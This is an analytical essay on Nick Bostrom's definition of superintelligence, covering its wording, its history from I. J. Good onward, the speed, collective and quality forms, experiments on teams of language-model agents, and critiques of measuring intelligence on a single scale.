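# Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the disputes over it

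## What the definition says and where it came from

The word "superintelligence" usually means an intellect far more capable than humans at almost every kind of mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known definition in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book about how such an intellect might come to exist and what could follow. People had been speculating about machines cleverer than their makers for half a century by then, and Bostrom had been writing on the subject since 1997, but the book brought it to a much wider public. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called the book by far the best work to date on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence, and noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it.

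On page 22 Bostrom defines a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ...". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, write that he "formalized" the term with this sentence. That word is too strong, because Bostrom wrote that "we can tentatively define" the term this way (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). Each phrase of the definition is also open to interpretation.

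### The definition phrase by phrase

The phrase "any intellect" does not restrict what a superintelligence is made of or where it came from. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the book's second chapter, lists the five routes that Bostrom considers: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (a working computer model of a scanned brain), improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. It is less clear what the word "intellect" excludes, because Bostrom used it in 1998 to rule out companies and the scientific community, but the 2014 list of routes includes organizations.

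Because of the words "greatly exceeds", a system only slightly better than the best humans at mathematics, negotiation and every other field would not meet the definition. Bostrom does not quantify "greatly". His nearest hint is on page 70, where, as Brundage reports, he suggests that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the distance between Einstein and a superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers's bolder 2010 definition, which appears in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This presupposes a scale that covers mice, humans and machines, and the definition does not supply one.

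"Cognitive performance" refers to results, so the system need not think as people do as long as it does better at the tasks. The word "cognitive" presumably excludes lifting and running, but the boundary is unclear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that seeing objects in a cluttered room and grasping things with five fingers take intelligence too. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch asked him to define the "domains of interest" more precisely and wondered whether "cognitive" narrowed them. Bostrom gave no list of domains, but replied that cognitive performance would include understanding what other people are thinking and trying to do, though not caring about them. Psychopaths, he said, are often good at reading minds but unmoved by what they find.

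"Humans" is the vaguest word in the sentence. It could mean a typical adult, the best person in each field, a team of experts, or everyone together, which are very different standards. The book uses more than one. A passage on page 63, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes a machine reaching parity with a human baseline, then with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally reaching "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above *contemporary* humanity taken together. The page 22 definition has no such qualifier, so if most people one day took some powerful cognitive enhancement, the standard would rise with them.

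In the remaining phrase, "virtually all domains of interest", a domain is a kind of cognitive task, such as mathematics, persuasion or planning, in which one can compare performances. "Virtually" allows exceptions, and "of interest" allows more because Bostrom does not say whose interest counts, so anyone can exclude a domain they find uninteresting. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute the book's main argument, calls the whole definition "provocative but fuzzy", and the complaint is hard to dispute for this phrase.

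### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom left some of the gaps deliberately. In the extract that Erler and Müller reproduce, he calls the definition "noncommittal" about how the superintelligence is implemented and about whether it has qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He grants that whether such a system is conscious might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his subject is the causes and effects of superintelligence. A machine could therefore qualify without any inner life, and having a far richer inner life than ours would not be enough to qualify.

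The passage does not mention goals, which Bostrom treats elsewhere in the book as separate from intelligence. Brundage summarizes Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" (page 107), which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that an agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, devote itself to counting blades of grass. Bostrom also discusses "oracles", systems that only answer questions. An oracle could meet the definition without pursuing any projects in the world. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book's third chapter, similarly distinguishes the ways one intellect can be better than another from other differences, such as whether an intellect is goal-directed or merely reflexive, nice or nasty.

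Planning and strategy are surely domains of interest, so a superintelligence has to be very good at them, and in the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. The fairest reading is that the definition requires an agent's skills but does not require the system to want anything. No definition could settle how stable that combination would be in a real machine.

### Six cases

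On page 52, Bostrom gives three easy cases of things that outperform humans at one task but are not superintelligences. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs beat us at chess. Each excels in a narrow domain but falls far short of us in most others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

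Writers disagree about what to call systems that greatly exceed humans in only one or a few domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) proposes "savant", a term that covers everything from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts how proteins fold. Erler and Müller prefer "domain-specific" superintelligence, a usage they trace to Bostrom's book, and apply it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and to AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. The 2021 paper objects that such phrases corrupt the definition. The objection is reasonable, because a "narrow superintelligence" lacks the breadth that the word is supposed to convey.

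A human genius does not meet the definition either. Einstein greatly exceeded most people in physics, but nobody greatly exceeds the rest of us in virtually everything. The page 70 comparison places even Einstein closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the next instalment of the same guide, lists enhancing biological cognition among the routes to superintelligence. A biologically enhanced person could therefore qualify, but only if the improvement was enormous and reached almost every domain, so a drug that doubled someone's memory would not be enough.

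The hardest case is a machine that beats everyone at everything except one skill. It meets the letter of the 2014 wording. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* is much more lenient, illustrating the concept with a hypothetical system that outperforms a human in all but three of twenty domains. But reading "virtually all" as a count of domains ignores their importance. A machine that can't plan more than a day ahead is far less formidable than one that can't write limericks, though each lacks only one skill. The count also depends on how one divides the domains, since persuasion might be one skill or twenty. The definition doesn't specify which failures matter, so anyone applying it has to decide.

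### From Good to Bostrom

Earlier versions of the definition were stricter in some places. All of them derive from the "ultraintelligent machine" of I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that human survival depended on building it early. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) kept the idea but allowed for other forms, including networked computers and cultured brain tissue. His *Superintelligence* (2009), a three-page essay that shares its title with the later book, worded the definition differently.

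| | Whom it must surpass | By how much | In what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | "far surpass" | "all the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | "much smarter" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2009 | "the best human brains" | "vastly outperforms" | "every significant cognitive domain" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" | "virtually all domains of interest" |

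The comparison class changed most. Good's machine has to outperform the cleverest person, and Bostrom's 1998 superintelligence has to outperform the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. The 2014 definition drops "the best" and refers only to "humans". A system that far outperforms the average adult in every subject but loses to the leading specialist in each would not meet the 1998 definition. It would meet the 2014 definition if "humans" means typical humans, though Bostrom probably did not intend to include it, given what he says about Einstein.

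The required margin over humans barely changed, since "much", "vastly" and "greatly" are equally imprecise. But the definition went from requiring an intellect to be "smarter" than humans to requiring it to exceed their "performance". The 1998 paper reports the name "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. Such an intellect would clearly perform better than a person on most tasks with a deadline, but whether it would be smarter is debatable.

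The 1998 definition also listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as abilities a superintelligence must have. The 2014 definition lists none. The old list prevented anyone from declaring a machine superintelligent for its mathematics and programming alone, but it also committed Bostrom to comparing people and machines in general wisdom, for which nobody has a good test. Dropping the list removed that problem but left only the phrase "of interest" to determine which abilities count. His view of intelligence seems not to have narrowed between the two definitions. In 2009 he still described it as a "panoply" of capacities that included creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning.

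Loosening Good's "all" to "virtually all" affects the argument that made the idea famous. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses us in all intellectual activities will design better machines than we can, those will design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" will follow. The first step is true by definition only because the definition has no exceptions. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the strict reading, in which the machine must far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. Bostrom also treated the step as true by definition in 2009, when he wrote that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than we are. Under the 2014 wording, the step needs an extra premise, that machine design is not among the exceptions "virtually all" permits. That premise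 is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that an intelligence explosion requires ability only in the domains involved in improving intelligence, so a system could set one off while remaining hopeless at poetry or diplomacy. If that is right, the definition is a poor fit for the argument about an intelligence explosion, because it requires abilities that an explosion does not need and does not guarantee the ability to improve intelligence.

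### Why the bar is general ability

Bostrom defined superintelligence broadly because he thinks that some profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". He writes on page 52 that software will keep overtaking people at one specific task after another, and that specialized systems will have many uses. But a chess program outperforms people only at chess, while a system that can also do science, persuade people and make long-range plans leaves them no area of mental work in which they keep an advantage.

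Superintelligence is related to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Gubrud was already using the phrase in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also lists this definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a more recent one from Google DeepMind, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This requires a system only to match humans at most tasks, whereas Bostrom's definition requires it to greatly exceed them at virtually all. Erler and Müller treat superintelligence in the strict sense as one form of AGI, but a machine that merely equalled a competent adult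 at everything would be an AGI without being superintelligent.

In the book, Bostrom uses the definition mainly to mark an endpoint. It doesn't specify how a superintelligence must be built, so he can treat all five routes as leading to the same place. According to the reading guide, he infers that having several possible paths makes it more likely that we will get there somehow. The definition also sets superintelligence well beyond AGI, which lets him ask how long it would take to get from one to the other. And since it describes ability but not motive, he can argue that great intelligence alone doesn't ensure good behaviour. None of these uses requires a sharp boundary, which may be why he was content with a tentative one.

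In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on how long to wait before launching superintelligence, Bostrom (2026) declines to define either AGI or superintelligence precisely, saying that the argument does not depend on exactly where the line between them falls. Instead of a definition, the paper's simplest model uses an assumed effect: superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those figures, a launch lengthens the average life as long as the risk of its killing everyone is below about 97%, however superintelligence is defined. A footnote adds that there may be no specific moment of launch, only a continuous process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy.

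The paper's practical advice depends more on a clear definition. For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Anyone following this advice would have to recognize when to stop.

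## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An intellect could greatly exceed human performance by thinking faster, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. Chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* defines each of these as a separate form of superintelligence. The three definitions differ slightly from Bostrom's general definition, and from each other, in whom a superintelligence has to outperform.

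### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Speed superintelligence* takes "a human intellect" to mean a typical human mind. Bostrom's simplest example, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

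A year has about 8,766 hours, so a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. In a four-hour afternoon it would do about four and a half years of thinking, a normal length for a doctorate. Bostrom also writes that if such a mind watched a friend drop a teacup, the cup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. This is a slight overestimate, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

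Bostrom expects large speedups because, by his estimates as reported in *Superintelligence 5*, digital components run about ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate with each other about two million times as fast. A machine would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because a brain has about 100 billion neurons working at once. In 1998 Bostrom estimated that a computer would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second to match one brain. On that estimate, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations a second.

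A fast mind also has to wait for everything outside it. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) imagines using a superfast mind to compute statistics from a phone directory while his hands still turn the pages at their normal speed. He suspects Bostrom of confusing a fast mind with a fast body. Bostrom doesn't seem to make that mistake in the teacup passage, since the cup falls slowly only from the mind's point of view, and he suggests in the chapter that a fast mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. But the phone directory example does show that speed helps least when a task depends on slower things outside the mind. Wilks doubts that a superfast diplomat would be a great success, presumably because the other side still needs its usual time to think. Clinical trials are also limited by how long the outside process takes.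 Whether a speed superintelligence meets the general definition therefore depends on how many of the "domains of interest" move at a pace set by other people or physical processes.

### Collective

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" in many very general domains. Ordinary collective intelligences include firms, work teams, academic communities, countries and humanity as a whole. They do best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. For example, different engineers can design the components of a space shuttle, and different staff can run the branches of a hamburger chain. A collective improves when it gains members or organizes them better.

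The phrase "any current cognitive system" is a much stricter standard than "humans". A speed superintelligence has to outpace a human mind, but a collective one has to outperform every existing organization, and presumably humanity as a whole. No present-day company can qualify, because it is a current system. Bostrom sets the threshold at the level of the early twenty-first century, and remarks that today's humanity might come close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

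The collective definition is less demanding about breadth, since it requires superiority in "many" very general domains, while the general definition requires it in "virtually all". A future research network that was unrivalled in science and engineering but very bad at conversation could therefore be a collective superintelligence without meeting the general definition.

Bostrom used a similar example in 1998 to exclude organizations from his definition altogether. He wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He dropped the first reason in his 2014 book, where he treats firms and academic communities as collective intelligences that could become superintelligent with enough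 improvement.

The second reason still has some force. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as any other person, but the organization adds no thinking at that moment. Any contribution it made came months or years earlier, when managers set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

It is also unclear how much a collective gains from new members. In the discussion below that guide, the commenter Phil Goetz reports that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blames organization, because scientists can read only so much of one another's work and most of the extra output goes unnoticed. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. Goetz had not put his data online, and the thread doesn't settle the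 matter. The cause matters here because a shortage of attention is a special problem for collectives, while a shortage of easy discoveries would slow down any kind of mind.

### Quality

The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. "Qualitatively" is hard to define, and Bostrom explains it with two analogies. One compares humans with other animals, which cannot do much of what we do, however much time they have. He attributes the gap largely to the design of our brains and less to our living in large societies. His evidence is the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, which have no giant collective intelligence to draw on.

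The other analogy compares people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it. Someone with face blindness may reason very well and still fail to recognize a friend's face. They can often identify the friend by voice or hair, but this is slower and less reliable than recognizing the face. Bostrom suggests that there may be talents no human has, and that we wouldn't notice their absence. *Superintelligence 5* lists dedicated software as one way a machine might acquire them. This software could be as powerful as our visual system, but for subjects in which we have to rely on slow general reasoning.

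The guide adds that a quality superintelligence need not be better or faster than us at what we can already do. If so, there is another mismatch with the general definition, because a machine with one new talent and otherwise ordinary abilities would count as a quality superintelligence but would not greatly exceed us in virtually all domains.

The distinction between speed and quality predates the book. In *FAQ*, a draft he circulated by email, Bostrom (1998) contrasted "weak" superintelligence, which is only fast, with "strong" superintelligence, which is also qualitatively superior. He argued that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. This scheme had no separate category for collectives.

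### What each form could build

The three forms suit different tasks. A collective is good at work that divides into parts, a fast mind at long chains of steps that each depend on the last, and a mind of higher quality at problems that people cannot solve in practice. In Bostrom's terms, a system's direct reach is what it can accomplish by itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it can accomplish by first building another system. He thinks the forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because any one of them "could, over time, develop the technology necessary to create any of the others". If he is right, it matters less which form comes first.

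Wilks finds this conclusion odd. He argues that processors have become enormously faster, but that this alone has not improved the quality of AI. The improvements came from better theories and algorithms, and from greater capacity. Human intelligence does not seem to depend on speed either, since brain processes are extremely slow compared with electronics. He therefore questions why a great deal of speed should produce quality if the two are independent.

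The best reply is that Wilks's evidence is about faster chips, which do no research, while Bostrom's claim is about faster minds. By definition, a speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, including inventing theories and algorithms, which Wilks credits for the improvements. A team of AI researchers running at 10,000 times human speed would have 10,000 years of thinking time per calendar year. They might have to wait for experiments and new hardware, but Bostrom allows for that by saying "over time."

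Still, the claim about indirect reach holds only if human minds can already understand how to make better ones, given time. Bostrom's own analogy puts this premise in doubt. A sped-up dog would never design a human mind, so a sped-up human may not be able to design something as far above us as we are above dogs. Progress in AI so far gives some reason to think humans can make better minds, but it cannot show how far that ability extends.

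### Whether a fast mind can replace a group

In *Superintelligence 5*, the researcher Katja Grace doubts that "collective" belongs on the list. She compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Collective intelligence seems to her more like a means to speed or quality than a separate way of being intelligent. It works only when a task divides into parallel parts, it usually requires more communication, and it cannot finish any single part as quickly as a comparable fast mind. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person would. She infers that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well.

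Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, makes part of this argument precise. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and s workers share that fraction, the job runs at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. When half the job must be done in sequence, even a million workers cannot quite double the speed, whereas a single mind running a thousand times as fast finishes the whole job in a thousandth of the time.

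Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the law applies to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks and varied how many depended on one another. Each team used copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When the work was assigned in advance, teams gained most on the parallel sets and almost nothing on the sequential ones, as the law predicts. On the sequential sets, teams used an average of 5.83 times as much text as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast.

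Teams with assigned tasks had a median speedup of 1.36, but teams that divided the work among themselves had a median of 0.88, slower than one agent working alone. Their agents overwrote one another's files and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. Self-organized teams did lose less time waiting for a slow member, because others could pick up unfinished work.

Speed aside, a group might produce better answers than a single mind. Grace considers the objection that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast mind could take varied approaches at different times. Testing this requires giving the team and the single agent equal resources, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) roughly does. It compares 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same tools and instructions.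 It also matches the total number of steps, so a lone agent gets more rounds of work than each member of a team. Some teams had a coordinator, some had members who talked among themselves, some had both, and some had members who worked separately until the end. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
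|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change over all tasks and team types was −0.3%, but results varied enormously. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft task was to craft objects, and each step changed what was possible next. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. Teams split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and two of the three jobs were unnecessary.

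The financial result counts against Grace's claim, at least for the models of 2025. The single agent had an equal budget of steps but did much worse, because it searched sources one at a time and covered too little. Grace could answer that it used its time badly and that a better agent would have played each specialist in turn, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also did not fully test Bostrom's idea of a collective, because the teams had at most four agents and a fixed budget, while his collectives grow more capable by adding members.

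Other work finds that simpler methods can match much of what teams achieve. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that many had compared a team with a single attempt by a single model. When the single model could also answer several times, or had a matched budget, the teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over five separate answers from the model, with no discussion, reached 74.7%.

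The majority vote could count as either one intellect trying five times or a collective of five. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes it with single agents because no attempt uses another's output. Bostrom's definition gives no rule for counting the "smaller intellects", and the count may be arbitrary for software that can run as any number of copies. This counting problem is a better argument for Grace's position than her claim that fast minds always win.

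Tran and Kiela (2026) also make a theoretical case for the single mind in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. Agents that pass summaries to one another can therefore lose information but not create it. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams that used the same amount of reasoning text. But the argument assumes a mind that makes perfect use of everything in front of it, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent loses track of its material or when more computing is available. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a proof by Tang and colleagues that a team's relative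 advantage grows as tasks get deeper and wider.

A group can therefore beat a comparable single mind when that mind's attention is limited, as it is for all existing minds. Digital groups might avoid some of the problems that hold human groups back. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that machine geniuses could copy themselves and trade experiences. Members that share memories directly need fewer meetings, but the more they share, the less reason there is to call them separate intellects. "Collective" is best understood as a way of building a superintelligence, while "speed" and "quality" describe how its thinking is better.

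### Whether speed can replace quality

In a later version of the FAQ, Bostrom (2003) raised a different argument that could undermine the distinction between speed and quality. A human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything that any computer can, by following the program one step at a time. If a superintelligence is a computer of some kind, such a human could eventually produce every answer it produces, and the two would differ only in speed, memory and reliability. The 2014 book repeats the point in a note. The physicist David Deutsch holds the stronger view that people are "universal explainers" who can come to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory.

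The argument weakens the analogy with dogs. A dog cannot follow written instructions, so no amount of time or paper would help it. If humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, we can infer little about the gap between us and a machine from the gap between dogs and us.

But "in principle" leaves out how long the computation would take. Bostrom's lower estimate for a system equal to one human brain is 10¹⁴ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 3.2 million years to reproduce one second of that system's thought. Even at a million times human speed, it would take more than three years. The general definition concerns performance, and nobody could use an answer that took three million years to arrive.

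Someone also has to find the right program before a person can follow it, and that person need not understand what it does. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory is universal in the same sense as a human with scrap paper, but it cannot do physics until somebody supplies the program. Quality in Bostrom's sense lies largely in the program, which extra speed and memory do not change. This would not count against Deutsch's view if people could discover and understand every such program themselves, but their ability to follow any set of instructions does not show that they can.

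## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be scaled up

Bostrom's general definition and his three forms of superintelligence all compare one mind with others. Critics object that there is no single scale for this comparison, and their argument has three premises: calling a machine smarter than humans requires one scale of intelligence; intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others; and no way of weighting those abilities into one score is more correct than the alternatives. If all three are true, neither "smarter than humans" nor "superintelligence" has a definite meaning.

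### Two versions of the objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence is not a single quantity in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He criticizes Bostrom for graphing intelligence like loudness, on one scale that rises from a small animal to a genius and eventually to machines far beyond both. Kelly knows of no evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on such a scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. He expects future machines to be different from us rather than above us, and predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

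Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more fully by criticising the linear model of intelligence, which assumes that all intelligent systems can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. They find this assumption in Bostrom's prediction that machines will "vastly exceed biology in general intelligence" (page 62), and in his ranking of a machine first against a human baseline and then against all of humanity (page 63). They argue that such a ranking would require someone to divide mental work into types of task, test the system on each type, and decide how much each result counts. One way of doing this, "Model X", might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible "Model Y" would give a very different number. Using human strengths as the standard doesn't help, because it favours what our species happens to be good at, and it would be just as reasonable to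 use dolphins' strengths, such as echolocation, at which humans are poor.

Müller (2020) makes the same point briefly in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are "well-ordered" in the mathematical sense. A ranking needs a slightly weaker assumption, which the critics also deny: of any two agents, one is at least as intelligent as the other.

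*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom's book uses three different notions of intelligence. On page 22, intelligence is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. On pages 70 and 76, it is a single measurable quantity, and on page 107, it is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Only the second notion is a scale. The definition of superintelligence is on page 22, so it might hold even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

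### Better in every domain

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten rejected the first premise. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but Felten says every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than he is because each beats him at every one of those skills.

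One system dominates another if it does better in every domain. Its total score is then higher under any weighting that gives every domain some positive weight, because every term in the sum is larger. People can therefore agree on which system ranks higher without agreeing on how much each domain counts. Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than humans is a claim about dominance, so he can hardly think such comparisons are meaningless.

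A reader of Felten's post replied that we know the component skills of a center fielder but may not know those of intelligence. This matters because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains rather than every one. If a system is not superior in some domains, the weight given to each domain can affect whether it meets the definition.

Suppose there are ten domains and humans score 50 in each. System A scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. System B scores 100 in five domains and 10 in the other five. If a system's weak domains carry a share w of the total weight, its overall score is 100(1 − w) + 10w, or 100 − 90w. This is higher than the human score of 50 only if w is less than 5/9, or about 56%.

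With equal weights, A scores 91 and B scores 55. A falls behind humans only if its one weak domain gets more than 56% of the weight. B drops to 46, behind humans, if each of its weak domains counts for 12% instead of 10%. The critics are therefore right about systems like B, where "smarter than humans" depends on a small and arbitrary choice of weights. But Bostrom's definition describes systems like A, which are ahead of humans under nearly every weighting.

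Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention other formulas for combining the scores, which give a low total to any system that is incompetent enough at an important task. In the extreme case, the overall score is the lowest individual score, so A gets 10 and humans get 50.

A's lead also depends on the list of domains. If someone splits its weak domain into eleven smaller ones, A leads in only nine of twenty domains, far short of "virtually all", even though the system hasn't changed. Its score with equal weights drops from 91 to 50.5, and splitting the domain into twelve would put it behind humans. So the definition needs an agreed list of domains, which it lacks, though it doesn't need a single scale.

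The word "greatly" causes a separate problem, because dominance shows that one system is better than another but not by how much. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that most test scores have the same limitation. Someone who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. The best chess programs never lose to humans, yet we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. Even when a machine clearly exceeds us in a domain, whether it does so "greatly" is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

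### Averaging over every possible task

One way to avoid arguing about the list of domains is to include everything. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence, now called the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. Each environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which ranges from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, and the weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Υ(π) is thus the agent's average performance across all environments in E, with simpler ones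 weighted more.

The formula doesn't refer to human interests, but its weights still depend on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of the reference machine that runs the program, because this choice affects the length of the shortest program. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess simple and gives it a large weight. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, there is some reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They concluded that the score is entirely subjective.

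Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action and punishes the second's. No machine could therefore dominate a squirrel across all tasks, and Felten's reply works only if the tasks are limited, for example to those "of interest".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score more loosely. It treats intelligence as a continuum from human level through superintelligence to a theoretical maximum, and gives this as a reason not to define exact thresholds. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, and that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score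 more relevant to people, but someone would again have to choose the tasks.

### What the speed of takeoff requires

Some of Bostrom's other claims require much more than a list of domains. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book's fourth chapter, gives his equation for how fast a machine would improve, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. A rate of change makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity with equal units.

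We cannot tell whether progress is accelerating just by ranking systems. Suppose that each year's best system scores 1, 2, 4 and then 8 on some index, which looks like exponential growth. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the same systems score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady growth. The ranking is the same in both cases.

Lewis argues that this is the situation with two popular graphs of AI progress. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. It rises roughly linearly. The other shows the "time horizon" measured by the research organization METR, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It rises exponentially. Lewis thinks the graphs are essentially the same except for the vertical axis. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon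 of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which he finds implausible.

Unlike his equation, Bostrom's categories of takeoff don't require a scale for measuring intelligence. A fast takeoff from human level to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Timing a takeoff requires only a way to recognize when each level is reached. His comparison of the village idiot, Einstein and a superintelligence does require a scale, because it is about how far apart they are in intelligence.

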